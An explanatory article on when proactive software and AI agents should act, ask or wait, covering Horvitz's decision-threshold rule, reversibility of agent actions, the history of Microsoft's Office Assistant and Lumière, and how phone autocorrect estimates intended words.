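# When AI agents should act unprompted: lessons from failed proactive assistants

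## When software acts unprompted, and a rule for deciding when it should

Proactive software acts unprompted, meaning that it does or offers something the user did not ask for at that moment, either on its own judgement or by a standing default. For example, a phone keyboard changes a word as someone types, a mail program proposes a reply, or a subscription renews itself each year. Consumer products have behaved this way since the 1990s, and in 2026 companies sell always-on agents, which are AI systems that keep running between requests and can start work in a user's accounts without being asked. Some of this behaviour is so welcome that people stop noticing it, while other cases have led to withdrawn features and lawsuits.

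In the 1990s, researchers on human–computer interaction disagreed about whether to build "agents" that sense what a user is doing and step in, or to improve the tools people use to do things themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft argued for combining the two and gave a rule for when an automated service should act, ask or stay idle. Most later work on the question starts from some version of that rule.

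Academic definitions of proactivity tend to be narrower than the one above. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), counts an intervention as proactive only if the system itself contributed something, such as the moment or the goal, and could have stayed silent. A timer that the user set last night doesn't qualify, because the user's own rule already determined everything it does. The wider definition is more useful for consumer software because it covers cases such as an automatic renewal that someone agreed to two years ago and has since forgotten. The software exercised no judgement, but that person did not ask for today's charge in any sense that matters to them.

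### Offering, acting with a chance to cancel, acting silently

Software can act unprompted in three ways. It can offer, which means showing a suggestion, a draft or a question and changing nothing else until the user accepts. It can act with a chance to cancel, either by counting down before the action takes effect or by announcing the action afterwards next to an undo button. The undo window is the time the user has to cancel or undo the action. Finally, software can act silently, changing something without drawing attention to the change.

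All three forms fit on an older scale, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed in 1978. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the human, and at level 8 it informs the human only if asked. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints the list in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and criticizes it. He argues that a single line from human control to automation suggests that designers must give up one to get the other, when good products often have plenty of both. His criticism seems to apply to the three forms too, since an offer that covers half the screen can take more control from the user than a silent correction that one keystroke reverses.

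(The word "silent" needs some care. Tang and colleagues use it for a system that does nothing at all. Here, software that does nothing is waiting, and software acts silently when it does something and does not mention it.)

### Two kinds of error, and what makes them expensive

Software makes an error of commission when it acts although the user did not want it to, or does the wrong thing, and an error of omission when it does nothing although the user would have wanted it to act. Engineers often call these false alarms and missed help.

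Errors of omission are harder to see than errors of commission. A system that makes a poor suggestion records the rejection, but, as Tang and colleagues point out, a system that stays idle gets no signal about whether the user needed help. Product logs therefore contain many errors of commission and hardly any of omission. A company that tunes a feature to raise its acceptance rate may end up with software that looks excellent in the logs but helps only in the easy moments.

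How much harm an error of commission does depends largely on reversibility, which is how completely someone can undo an action's effects and how much time and effort that takes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act |
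| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved earlier |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never without explicit authorisation |

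Exact restoration is a demanding standard. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An email fails the last condition once it arrives, and a public post fails it once someone reads it, even if the agent later deletes the post.

Assigning actions to classes is also harder than the table suggests. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 software tools that agents can call. It lists 203 as changing something and classes 115 of those as irreversible. When Sufi rechecked a sample with suggestions from an AI system, he matched the register on 75 of 148 ratings and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the register had. Although one reviewer using AI suggestions is thin evidence of which ratings were right, the disagreement is decent evidence that whether an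 action can be undone is a judgement, which a product team can easily get wrong in its own favour.

A class label also omits the cost of undoing an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) proposes measuring reversibility by that cost, and having an agent turn to a human before it acts if no acceptable budget guarantees that the action can be undone.

Visibility is how likely the user is to notice that the software acted, and what it did, while there is still time to undo it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user can read a chatbot's mistake on the screen and discard it before it changes anything else, whereas an agent's mistake persists outside the conversation, and later steps may build on it before anyone looks.

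The last term is the default, which is what happens if the user makes no choice. A feature is opt-in if it stays off until the user turns it on, and opt-out if it runs until the user turns it off.

### Horvitz's rule

Software can rarely be sure what a user wants. It can only estimate the probability, *p*, that the user has a particular goal from evidence such as the text of the email on the screen. Horvitz's rule uses this probability to compare the expected value of acting with the expected value of waiting. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number between zero and one for how good it is for the user. In Horvitz's notation, A stands for the action, G for the user having the goal that the action serves, and ¬ for "not".

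| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| Software waits | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = *p* × u(A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(A,¬G)

EU(wait) = *p* × u(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(¬A,¬G)

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The line for waiting is higher at *p* = 0, where the user certainly does not want the action, and the line for acting is higher at *p* = 1. The lines cross somewhere in between, at a point Horvitz calls *p*\*, the action threshold. The software should wait when *p* is below this threshold and act when it is above.

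The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted interruption does more damage, so u(A,¬G) falls and the threshold rises. A larger screen lowers the threshold, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user was looking at. If the user is in a hurry, going without wanted help hurts more, so u(¬A,G) falls and the threshold falls too.

Four utilities are awkward to work with, and only two differences between them matter. Let *B* be the gain from a wanted action, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let *C* be the cost of an unwanted one, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Setting the two expected utilities equal gives *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, and solving for *p* gives

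*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wanted action does as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the software should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the action. If the harm is nine times the good, it should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.9.

Medicine has the same formula. A doctor who cannot run any more tests has to decide how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its harms. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's classic answer is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the threshold above with *H* in place of *C*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calls the model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but reports that clinicians have not used it widely, partly because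 its thresholds look implausibly far from those doctors act on. That is a reason for some caution about putting rough numbers into the formula.

The rule also covers standing defaults. When a company switches a feature on for everybody, it has no evidence about any particular person, so *p* becomes roughly the share of users who want the feature. If that share is 30 percent, switching it on for everybody makes sense only if each person who wants it gains more than about 2.3 times what each of the others loses.

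### Asking as a third option

Software can also ask first, usually through an approval prompt, which requests the user's consent before a particular action. Horvitz adds asking as a third line on the graph. A question usually bothers a user who does not want the action less than the action itself would, though it is usually a little worse for a user who does want it than having the thing done already. The line for asking therefore tends to be the highest over some middle range of probabilities, so there are two thresholds instead of one, the first between waiting and asking and the second between asking and acting.

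The short form extends easily to asking if a question reduces the value of the outcome by the same amount, *q*, whatever the answer. If waiting has a value of zero, asking is worth *pB* − *q*, because users who want the action say yes and get it, while the others lose only the time the question took. Acting without asking is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. So asking is better than waiting when *p* exceeds *q*/*B*, and acting is better than asking when *p* exceeds 1 − *q*/*C*.

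The software should ask when *p* falls between those two values. If *q* is larger than *BC*/(*B* + *C*), no such range exists, so the software should never ask and should go back to the single threshold *p*\*. This assumes that users read the question and answer it correctly. If a user clicks "yes" to everything, asking adds the loss *q* without preventing any unwanted actions.

Doctors use the same split. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect diagnostic test replaces the single treatment threshold with two: a probability of disease above which testing is worthwhile, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. For software, asking the user serves as the test. Tang and colleagues add that a question has no value as information if no possible answer would change what the system believes, what it has permission to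 do or what it should do next, a condition that designers of approval prompts could apply.

### A worked example in minutes

Suppose that wanted help saves the user 2 minutes and that a question takes up a quarter of a minute. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

In the first example, the software opens a calendar window, and a mistake wastes only the half minute the user takes to close it. If the software can't ask first, *p*\* is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Above that threshold it should act even when the user probably doesn't want it to, because the gain from a correct act is four times the loss from a wrong one. If the software can ask, it should wait below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.5, and act above 0.5.

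Now suppose that an unwanted act costs 60 minutes, as it might with an email that nobody can recall.

| Cost of an unwanted act | Threshold without asking | Ask above | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 60 minutes | 0.97 | 0.125 | 0.996 |

The software should now send the email without asking only if it would be wrong fewer than about four times in a thousand. Few systems that infer human intentions are reliably that accurate, so in practice it should ask first.

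The threshold for asking is the same in both rows because it depends on how much time a question takes up and how much the help is worth, not on the harm from a wrong act. At that threshold, seven out of eight questions go to someone who does not want the action, which is tolerable only if questions take up little time. If each question takes up a full minute because it breaks someone's concentration, the software should not ask when the probability that the person wants the action is below 0.5. In the calendar case, a question that takes up more than 24 seconds is never worth asking.

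Some people would object to deciding whether to send the email by probability alone. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit on which actions the system may consider, and object to treating it as a factor that a large enough benefit can outweigh. In their scheme, software without verified permission may ask for it but may not act, even if the user has accepted similar actions before. This correction seems necessary, because under a rule that counts only expected minutes, a high enough probability would justify sending anything.

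### What an undo button is worth

Horvitz's rule accounts for undoing an action and noticing it in a single term, the utility of an unwanted action. The extension below separates the two. It was made for this reference, is not in Horvitz's paper, and is based on arithmetic rather than data.

Say that software archives a message that the user still had to answer. If the user misses this, the harm, *H*, is 60 minutes of apologies and repair. If the user notices in time, moving the message back costs *u*, half a minute. With *n* as the probability of noticing in time, the expected cost of an unwanted act is

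*C* = *n* × *u* + (1 − *n*) × *H*

| User notices in time | Expected cost of an unwanted act | Threshold without asking | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 minutes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 99 percent | 1.1 minutes | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 95 percent | 3.5 minutes | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Half the time | 30 minutes | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An undo button helps only if the user notices the mistake. If users notice every mistake, archiving the wrong message is no worse than opening the wrong window. If they notice 95 percent, the expected harm is already seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the one mistake in twenty that they overlook. If they notice only half, the undo button does little more than halve the harm, and the threshold for acting is almost the same as it would be without one.

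Improving visibility therefore often lowers the threshold more than improving the undo itself. If users notice 95 percent of the time, making the undo instantaneous lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.60, while getting them to notice 99 percent of the time lowers it to 0.35.

The formula assumes that undo always works, so it sets the threshold too low when undo can fail. Waghmare and Sufi tested several cases where it did fail. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work, in every variant they tried. A more careful procedure that merged the versions kept the later work, but it had to stop and defer when both edits touched the same line. In another experiment, they typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox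 restored text in a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor. They ran these tests on a few made-up documents, so the results show that such failures occur but not how common they are. If undo fails even one time in ten, the threshold in the 95 percent case rises from 0.63 to about 0.82.

### LookOut, the system built on the rule

Horvitz developed the rule on a prototype called LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below the lower threshold, asked the user if it was between the two thresholds, and went ahead if it was above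 the higher one. When it went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and save. If it could not find a specific time, it showed the most likely day, week or month. Users could set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, like the Office Assistant that Microsoft was then shipping. If the user did not reply, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

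LookOut also timed its offers, holding them back until the user had probably finished reading. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service by hand. The delays were a matter of seconds and rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used such a curve to decide how long to wait, and it could fit a new one to an individual user's habits. The basic rule doesn't account for waiting, because it treats the choice as a single moment. Software that waits a few seconds can still help, and by then it may have better evidence and a more receptive user.

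The action suited the purpose because nothing entered the calendar until the user saved it, the result appeared in front of the user, and the user could dismiss a wrong guess by closing one window. LookOut is therefore weak evidence of how the rule performs when mistakes are serious or hard to see. The paper also doesn't report a trial of whether people scheduled meetings faster with LookOut. Microsoft Research's page on *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) includes a widely broadcast television commercial in which Horvitz demonstrates the system, but LookOut never shipped. In *AI as Design Material*, university lecture slides that teach the rule as "act, ask, or wait", Bilge Mutlu traces the same pattern in later products, such as calendars that add events from email.

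All these calculations depend on *p*, so a system with good thresholds can still decide badly if its probabilities are wrong. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant around a threshold of the same general form and tested it on recorded activity from coding, writing and daily life. A panel of language models judged when help was welcome. They first applied the thresholds to a model whose probabilities were not calibrated, so events it rated at 70 percent did not reliably happen 70 percent of the time. A plain cut-off of 0.5 caught 92 percent of the moments when help was welcome, and 28 percent of the interventions were false alarms. A threshold based on the harm of each kind of error caught only 39 percent, with 40 percent false alarms. The complete system, after training on better probability estimates, caught 99 percent with 23 percent false alarms. A developer without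 trustworthy probabilities may be better off using a crude cut-off, or limiting the system to acts that do little harm when they are wrong.

Horvitz surrounded the rule with twelve design principles. Several of them amount to ways of changing its terms, and six apply directly to consumer products (the numbers are Horvitz's):

- Time a service by the user's attention, and put it off if a later moment would distract less (3).
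- Settle important doubts by asking, but count the cost of bothering people needlessly (5).
- Let users start and stop the service directly (6).
- Keep poor guesses cheap, with offers that expire and natural ways to turn them down (7).
- Match the precision of the service to the uncertainty. Doing less, but doing it correctly, spares the user a costly undo (8).
- Keep learning from what the user does (12).

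## The Microsoft Office Assistant, 1997 to 2007

The Office Assistant was an animated character that answered questions and offered tips in Word, Excel and the other Microsoft Office programs. Microsoft introduced it in Office 97, switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. Users could choose among several characters, but most people remember the default, a paperclip with eyes and eyebrows officially named Clippit but better known as Clippy. People still often compare unwanted help to Clippy. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players objected to an AI helper that kept interrupting them, and the paper compares the problem to Clippy.

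The Assistant's offers should have been nearly harmless, because they appeared in plain sight, changed nothing in the document, and were supposed to disappear with a click. Horvitz's rule gives such offers a low action threshold, so software may make them even to people who probably don't want them. The Assistant's failure is an awkward case for the rule because Horvitz's own research group supplied part of the technology. Horvitz and the Office team explain the failure differently.

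### The guru down the hall

Office kept gaining commands in the early 1990s, and users could not find them. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, recalls in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his memoir Hardcore Software, that customers wrote in to request features the product already had. Microsoft had tried thick manuals, tutorials, a tip of the day and "wizards" that led the user through a task in steps, and eventually there was so much help that it needed its own overview. People instead asked the office guru, a colleague who had taken the time to master the software. For Office 97, the team set out to make the product provide the kind of help that colleague gave.

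A guru can make sense of a vague question, notices when someone is struggling, and is easier to talk to than a manual. Microsoft had already made progress on interpreting vague questions with the Answer Wizard in Office 95, which matched ordinary phrases to help topics. The team drew on Lumière, a Microsoft Research project, for ways to notice when users were struggling, and on the product Microsoft Bob for the friendly manner.

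Microsoft launched Bob in January 1995 as a friendlier layer on top of Windows for home users. It showed a house where users clicked on a pad of paper to write a letter or a chequebook to do their accounts, and a cartoon puppy guided them. Trower (2010), who founded Microsoft's first interface design team, writes in *Bob and Beyond* that many users found it childish and condescending. Bob also gave them no help with tasks that only Windows itself could do. Bob failed, but the Office group took over its code.

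Bob and the Assistant both drew heavily on the work of Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two Stanford researchers who found that people apply social rules to computers. In an experiment that Trower describes, people took a short survey on a computer and then rated the experience on either the same computer or a different one. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, just as people are more positive about someone when that person is asking. Nass and Reeves found similar effects for team loyalty and gender bias, although the participants knew they were dealing with a machine. Karen Fries, who managed the Bob project, hoped to make use of these reactions. The same research implied a risk, because people who respond socially to a program will also resent it when it seems rude.

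### How Lumière decided when to interrupt

Horvitz's group started Lumière in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013, the online copy of a 1998 paper) describes it most fully. The group began by having people play the part of the software. Experts in another room watched the screens of users with different levels of skill as they worked through tasks in Excel, and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The users believed that an experimental help system was tracking them.

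The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously even when it didn't fit what they were doing, and began trying out the features it mentioned. This persuaded the expert that the guess had been right, so the expert gave more advice in the same wrong direction. With practice, the experts became more cautious about giving advice, broke it into small steps and worded it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

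The studies also showed what behaviour suggests that someone needs help, such as hunting through menus, pausing suddenly after steady work, or undoing something a moment after doing it. The group then built a prototype for Excel that looked for these signs. It worked as follows:

1. A special version of Excel passed on a stream of small events, including menu visits, dialogue boxes and selected cells. The prototype combined them into more meaningful patterns, such as "menu surfing" or a pause after scrolling.
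2. A Bayesian network, which is a model of how likely each observation is under each possible cause, turned these patterns into a probability for each of about 40 problems the user might be having. Evidence counted for less as it got older. The model could also take account of the user's skill, using a stored record of tasks completed and help topics read.
3. If the user typed a question, the prototype combined the evidence from its words with the evidence from the user's actions.
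4. A separate calculation estimated the probability that the user would like help at that moment.
5. When this second probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the help that seemed most relevant.

To illustrate the fourth step with hypothetical figures, suppose that users would welcome help at one moment in ten, and that they pause for a long time after searching the menus at 40 percent of those moments and 5 percent of the others. Such a pause raises the probability that help is welcome from 10 percent to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.045), or about 47 percent. The probability is no higher because people also pause for other reasons, such as an unrelated distraction, which the model allowed for.

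The separation between the second and fourth steps is important to what came later, because a program can identify with high confidence what someone is doing without any evidence that they want help with it.

Users set the threshold with a slider in the help window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". Horvitz calls it a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, a web page about the research. The window did not take keyboard focus, so users could keep typing. If they ignored the window, it displayed "Sorry for the Bother" in its title bar and closed. The prototype then offered no more unprompted help until its estimate of the most likely topics changed.

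### What shipped in Office 97

Microsoft released Office 97 in November 1996. According to Horvitz's group and Nass, Microsoft left much of the prototype out of the product.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns built up over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | Recorded and used | Ignored |
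| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed separately |
| Unprompted help | When a probability passed the user's threshold | When a fixed rule matched |
| After a refusal | No repeat until the likely topics changed | The letter offer came back every time |

Office 97 used Bayesian inference only when users asked for help. Sinofsky gives an example in *More about learning from the past*, a blog post he wrote as Microsoft prepared to show Office 2007 in public. Someone who chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked on the character would get suggestions about printing. The unprompted tips came from what Horvitz calls a "relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team put on top.

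Under the most notorious rule, if someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed Return, the character popped up with a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Watters recalls in *Who Cares to Chat?* that the user could accept help or continue without it. Accepting opened a four-step Letter Wizard, which Sinofsky describes as incredibly complicated, with many options that mostly went unused.

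### Two accounts of the failure

Horvitz blames the rules. He writes that as soon as his group heard of the plan, it worried that the rules would distract people. The group hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to step in.

Sinofsky remembers that decision as the hardest part of the feature. In his view, the AI approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. He also calls the letter rule "really the mistake". He was hurt by an interview in *The Economist* in which, by his account, the researcher behind the Bayesian work blamed the failure on Office using too little of it.

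The probabilistic trigger can't have failed with customers, because they never had it. In their 1998 paper, Horvitz and colleagues write that Office 97 did not use the feature that offered help based on a probability, and that users got the results of the inference only when they asked. They were writing three years before Microsoft demoted the Assistant, and they presented it as a descendant of their own work, so they had little reason to disown it. Sinofsky's blog post also describes an Assistant that the user had to click first. Trower, who was on neither team, recalls that the Office group came up with its own design for what the characters would offer to help with.

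Sinofsky may mean that the Office team tried it during development and found that it didn't work well enough. That is quite possible, since the paper gives no reason for leaving it out. The paper also offers little evidence that it would have succeeded. The prototype covered a tiny fraction of what Office needed, and Horvitz and colleagues report no trial of how often users welcomed its unprompted offers. Human experts had struggled with the same job. In the PRISM experiments by Fu and colleagues, a threshold based on poor probabilities did worse than a crude cut-off, which is a further reason for doubt.

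Horvitz's memory that he worried beforehand may also be a little unreliable. His web page mentions Office 2003, so he wrote or revised it after the Assistant had become a joke, and the 1998 paper contains no such warning.

Still, the two men agree more than Sinofsky's irritation suggests, since both single out a fixed rule for interrupting. Nobody tested whether Lumière would have done better at the scale of Office. But the parts that seem most useful in hindsight needed hardly any AI. A slider, a window that closed by itself and a record of past refusals would have improved the letter rule as much as they would have improved a Bayesian one.

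### Good tests and a bad reception

From early 1994, Microsoft's team ran what Sinofsky calls its most intensive usability testing of any feature up to then, and repeated some tests in Japan and Europe. The character usually surprised test participants, and they often praised it. Technically expert users were much more hostile. Some wanted to turn it off at once, and others said it wasn't for them but might suit somebody else.

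The Assistant tested well partly because a test session mostly captures a user's first encounter with a feature, when the animation is new and the user hasn't yet refused any suggestions. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, an article from SIGCIS, a society of computing historians, cites Microsoft manager Chris Pratley's remark that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use. Even new users found it obnoxious by the third or fourth identical suggestion.

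In *Clippy and User Experience* (2004), Dennis Kennedy, who liked the Assistant himself, quotes Pratley as saying that users divided about evenly between love and hate, but that many of those who hated it felt strongly. This is only an insider's estimate. If it is roughly right, the rule for standing defaults explains why the Assistant should not have been on for everybody. When half the users want a feature, turning it on for everyone is justified only if they gain more than the others lose.

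For his senior thesis at Stanford, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen agents to find out whether the idea of the Assistant or its execution was at fault. He concluded that both were, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. The main fault was the offer to help write letters. Users need to feel in control of the program and expect an agent to follow ordinary etiquette. The Assistant failed on both counts, though some people found it helpful or even entertaining. Swartz also found that people's reactions depended on the agent's appearance and behaviour, especially in combination with the label they attached to it.

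*About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes two of his less familiar observations. Beginners, the people the Assistant was meant for, were unsure what it was supposed to do and turned to other people for help anyway. More experienced users blamed the Assistant for things it had not done, such as automatic formatting, because they were so used to software as a passive tool that they attributed any independent action to the character. Even with a visible character, users evidently may not know which part of a program has acted.

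Sinofsky came to doubt the original diagnosis that complexity slowed people down. He now thinks the cause was fear that one wrong command could undo hours of work, which an assistant that suggested more commands did little to relieve.

### Off by default in 2001, removed in 2007

Microsoft (2001) announced on 11 April 2001 that Office XP, due on 31 May, would come with the Assistant turned off by default. Users could turn it back on. The company said the new version was so easy to use that nobody needed Clippy any more. It also promoted Office XP by sponsoring a website full of complaints about the paperclip, as WNYC Studios reported that week in *Mr. Clippy* (2001).

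That announcement was Clippy's official retirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today*, but the Assistant remained as a dormant option in Office XP and Office 2003. Microsoft removed it entirely in Office 2007, as Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) note in *Intelligent Failures*, a study of the jokes about Clippy that continued after its removal. Office 2007 went on general sale in January 2007.

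Users could turn the Assistant off from the start. Sinofsky says the team added the setting, after much hesitation, because technical users had reacted with hostility. But in the passage Kennedy quotes, Pratley admits that the Assistant sometimes came back after being turned off, and that Microsoft did not fix this until Office XP.

### Why a visible and nearly free offer failed

The letter rule recognised letters well, since someone who types "Dear Ms Jones" is almost certainly writing one. But Office also used the greeting as a sign that the person wanted help, and most people who know how to begin a letter can manage the rest. One student told The Harvard Crimson that he had learned to write letters in grade two. In Lumière's terms, Office estimated the user's goal very well but did not estimate whether an interruption was welcome.

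Even so, a single offer would have done little harm. Suppose that wanted help saves two minutes and that closing an unwanted offer takes five seconds. The action threshold is then 5/125, or 0.04, so the offer is worth making even if only one user in twenty acts on it. Repeated offers are harder to justify, because each refusal suggests that the user is less likely to accept the next one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate that starts from an even chance, the probability that someone will accept after *n* refusals in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). After 24 refusals this is below 0.04, and the software should stop.

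Those assumptions favor the Assistant. If the complicated wizard saves only half a minute and the interruption breaks the writer's concentration for as long, the threshold is 0.5, and one refusal is enough reason to stop offering. All these figures are illustrative, and the calculation treats all letters as alike. Yet the Assistant repeated the offer however often the user had turned it down, as Nass complains in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, and it never learned anyone's name or preferences. Nass thought that fixing these habits would have required advanced artificial intelligence, but the letter offer seems to have needed little more than a counter and a "don't ask again" button. The failure to learn from refusals was probably the Assistant's most damaging fault and the easiest to fix.

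The Assistant's offers were more disruptive because they were badly timed and hard to dismiss. The character appeared just after the salutation, when the writer presumably had the next line in mind, whereas LookOut waited until the user had probably finished reading. Unlike Lumière's small window, the Assistant did not go away when ignored. Trower recalls that after installation the character blocked the program until the user acknowledged it, and that it later kept reappearing uninvited after users tried to dismiss it. It also danced when the user saved a file.

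Being able to undo the offer could not help with any of this. Closing the balloon left the document unchanged, but the user had already been distracted. Visibility did not help either. It protects people from mistakes they would otherwise overlook, but an unwanted interruption does harm because people notice it.

The character's share of the blame is the hardest to judge. Microsoft's guidance for developers, *Social Interaction*, warns that a figure with eyes and a mouth raises people's social expectations, and the Assistant kept disappointing them. For example, Genius, an Einstein lookalike offered as an alternative to Clippy, sneezed when the user asked it to leave. In experimental research that Mental Floss describes in *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy*, people enjoyed a computer game less when their help came from a humanlike figure, apparently because they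 felt less autonomous. But *Making Agents Less Annoying* describes the wider evidence on animated agents as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory.

In 1998, Nass tried to rescue Clippy with a new routine. The character asked whether its advice had helped and, if the user said no, got angry at Microsoft and urged the user to send the company a complaint. All twenty-five people who saw this version loved it, although the help was no better. This suggests that manners matter, but like Microsoft's early tests, it measured first impressions of something new and funny. People might have tired of the joke after seeing it several times.

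The character probably made the interruptions more annoying without being the main reason people objected to them. Word had already been announcing the letter feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen, and Sinofsky says this is why the team thought the new offer would be acceptable. He doesn't report how people reacted to the bar, so it is weak evidence of how much difference the character made. SIGCIS suggests a better comparison, the red line under misspelled words. The line also appears unprompted, and it is often wrong because it marks any word missing from the dictionary. But it doesn't cover anything on the screen or require a response, so a writer can ignore a hundred mistaken ones without clicking.

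## Autocorrect on phones and in word processors

Word's spelling checker was more intrusive before it used red underlines. According to Microsoft's *In memory of the man who put red and green squiggles under words* (2026), early versions checked spelling whenever the user paused, and anyone who then wanted to save and leave had to wait for the check to finish. Many people turned the checker off. The programmer Tony Krueger made it run without holding up other work. His version underlined doubtful words and left the decision to the writer.

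Autocorrect goes further and replaces the word. Microsoft introduced it in Word 6.0 in 1993, according to Neowin's *Thank Microsoft for autocorrect*. Word already had a glossary, which turned a short code into longer text or a company logo when the user pressed F3. Dean Hachamovitch of Microsoft realised that the glossary could also correct common mistakes, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Language Hat's *The History of Autocorrect*. AutoCorrect changed "teh" to "the" without the user pressing F3, and this was almost never wrong because hardly anyone means to type "teh".

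The first iPhone, released in June 2007, needed correction much more. Its keyboard was a picture on glass, with keys narrower than a fingertip and no edges to feel. Apple's software therefore tried to correct almost any word it didn't recognise. It showed the proposed word in a small bubble next to the typed one and made the change when the user pressed the space bar, unless they had tapped the bubble to dismiss it.

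### How a corrector estimates what someone meant

A corrector weighs how common a word is against how easily someone who meant it could have typed the letters on the screen. The standard method treats the typed text as a message that picked up errors on its way from the writer's head, so engineers call it the noisy-channel model. If *x* is what the user typed and *w* is a word the user may have meant, then

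P(*w* | *x*) = P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(*x*)

P(*w*) is the probability of the word before the corrector uses the typed letters, and P(*x* | *w*) is the probability that someone who means that word types those letters. P(*x*) is the same for every candidate, so the corrector can rank them by P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*).

In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed and Errors*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) recorded "tge" as one of the most frequent typos.

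| Intended word | How common it is | Chance of typing "tge" when meaning it | Product, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 250,000 |
| age | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| TGE, a company | 1 in 10 million | 95 in 100 | 95 |

The probability that the user meant "the", which is the *p* in Horvitz's rule, is above 99.9 percent and passes almost any threshold. But someone who works at TGE might write the name once in every thousand words. The last product is then 950,000, and the probability of "the" falls to about 21 percent. A corrector that uses only general word frequencies will still change the name every time.

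The preceding words also help a corrector choose the right word. Alharbi and colleagues' own corrector compared only spellings, and when someone typed "ma" for "am", it produced "man". After "I", "am" is far more likely than "man". A language model estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it.

Older keyboards counted short sequences of words, but newer ones use neural networks, which can take in more of the sentence. Keyboards can also use where the finger lands, since a touch on the border between G and H is weak evidence for either letter. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry Design*, describe a move towards neural and "federated" models that adapt to the individual. In federated learning, each phone improves the model using its owner's typing, then sends back the model changes instead of the typed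 text. In 2023 Apple began using a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, for autocorrect on the iPhone. It runs on the phone itself.

### Typing speed with corrections and with suggestions

Phone keyboards use these probabilities in two ways. Autocorrect replaces a word when the user finishes it, usually by pressing the space bar. A suggestion bar above the keys typically shows three words and changes nothing until the user taps one. On iPhones, the left slot often holds the letters exactly as typed, and tapping it prevents autocorrect from replacing them, as Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) note in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption of Word Suggestions*.

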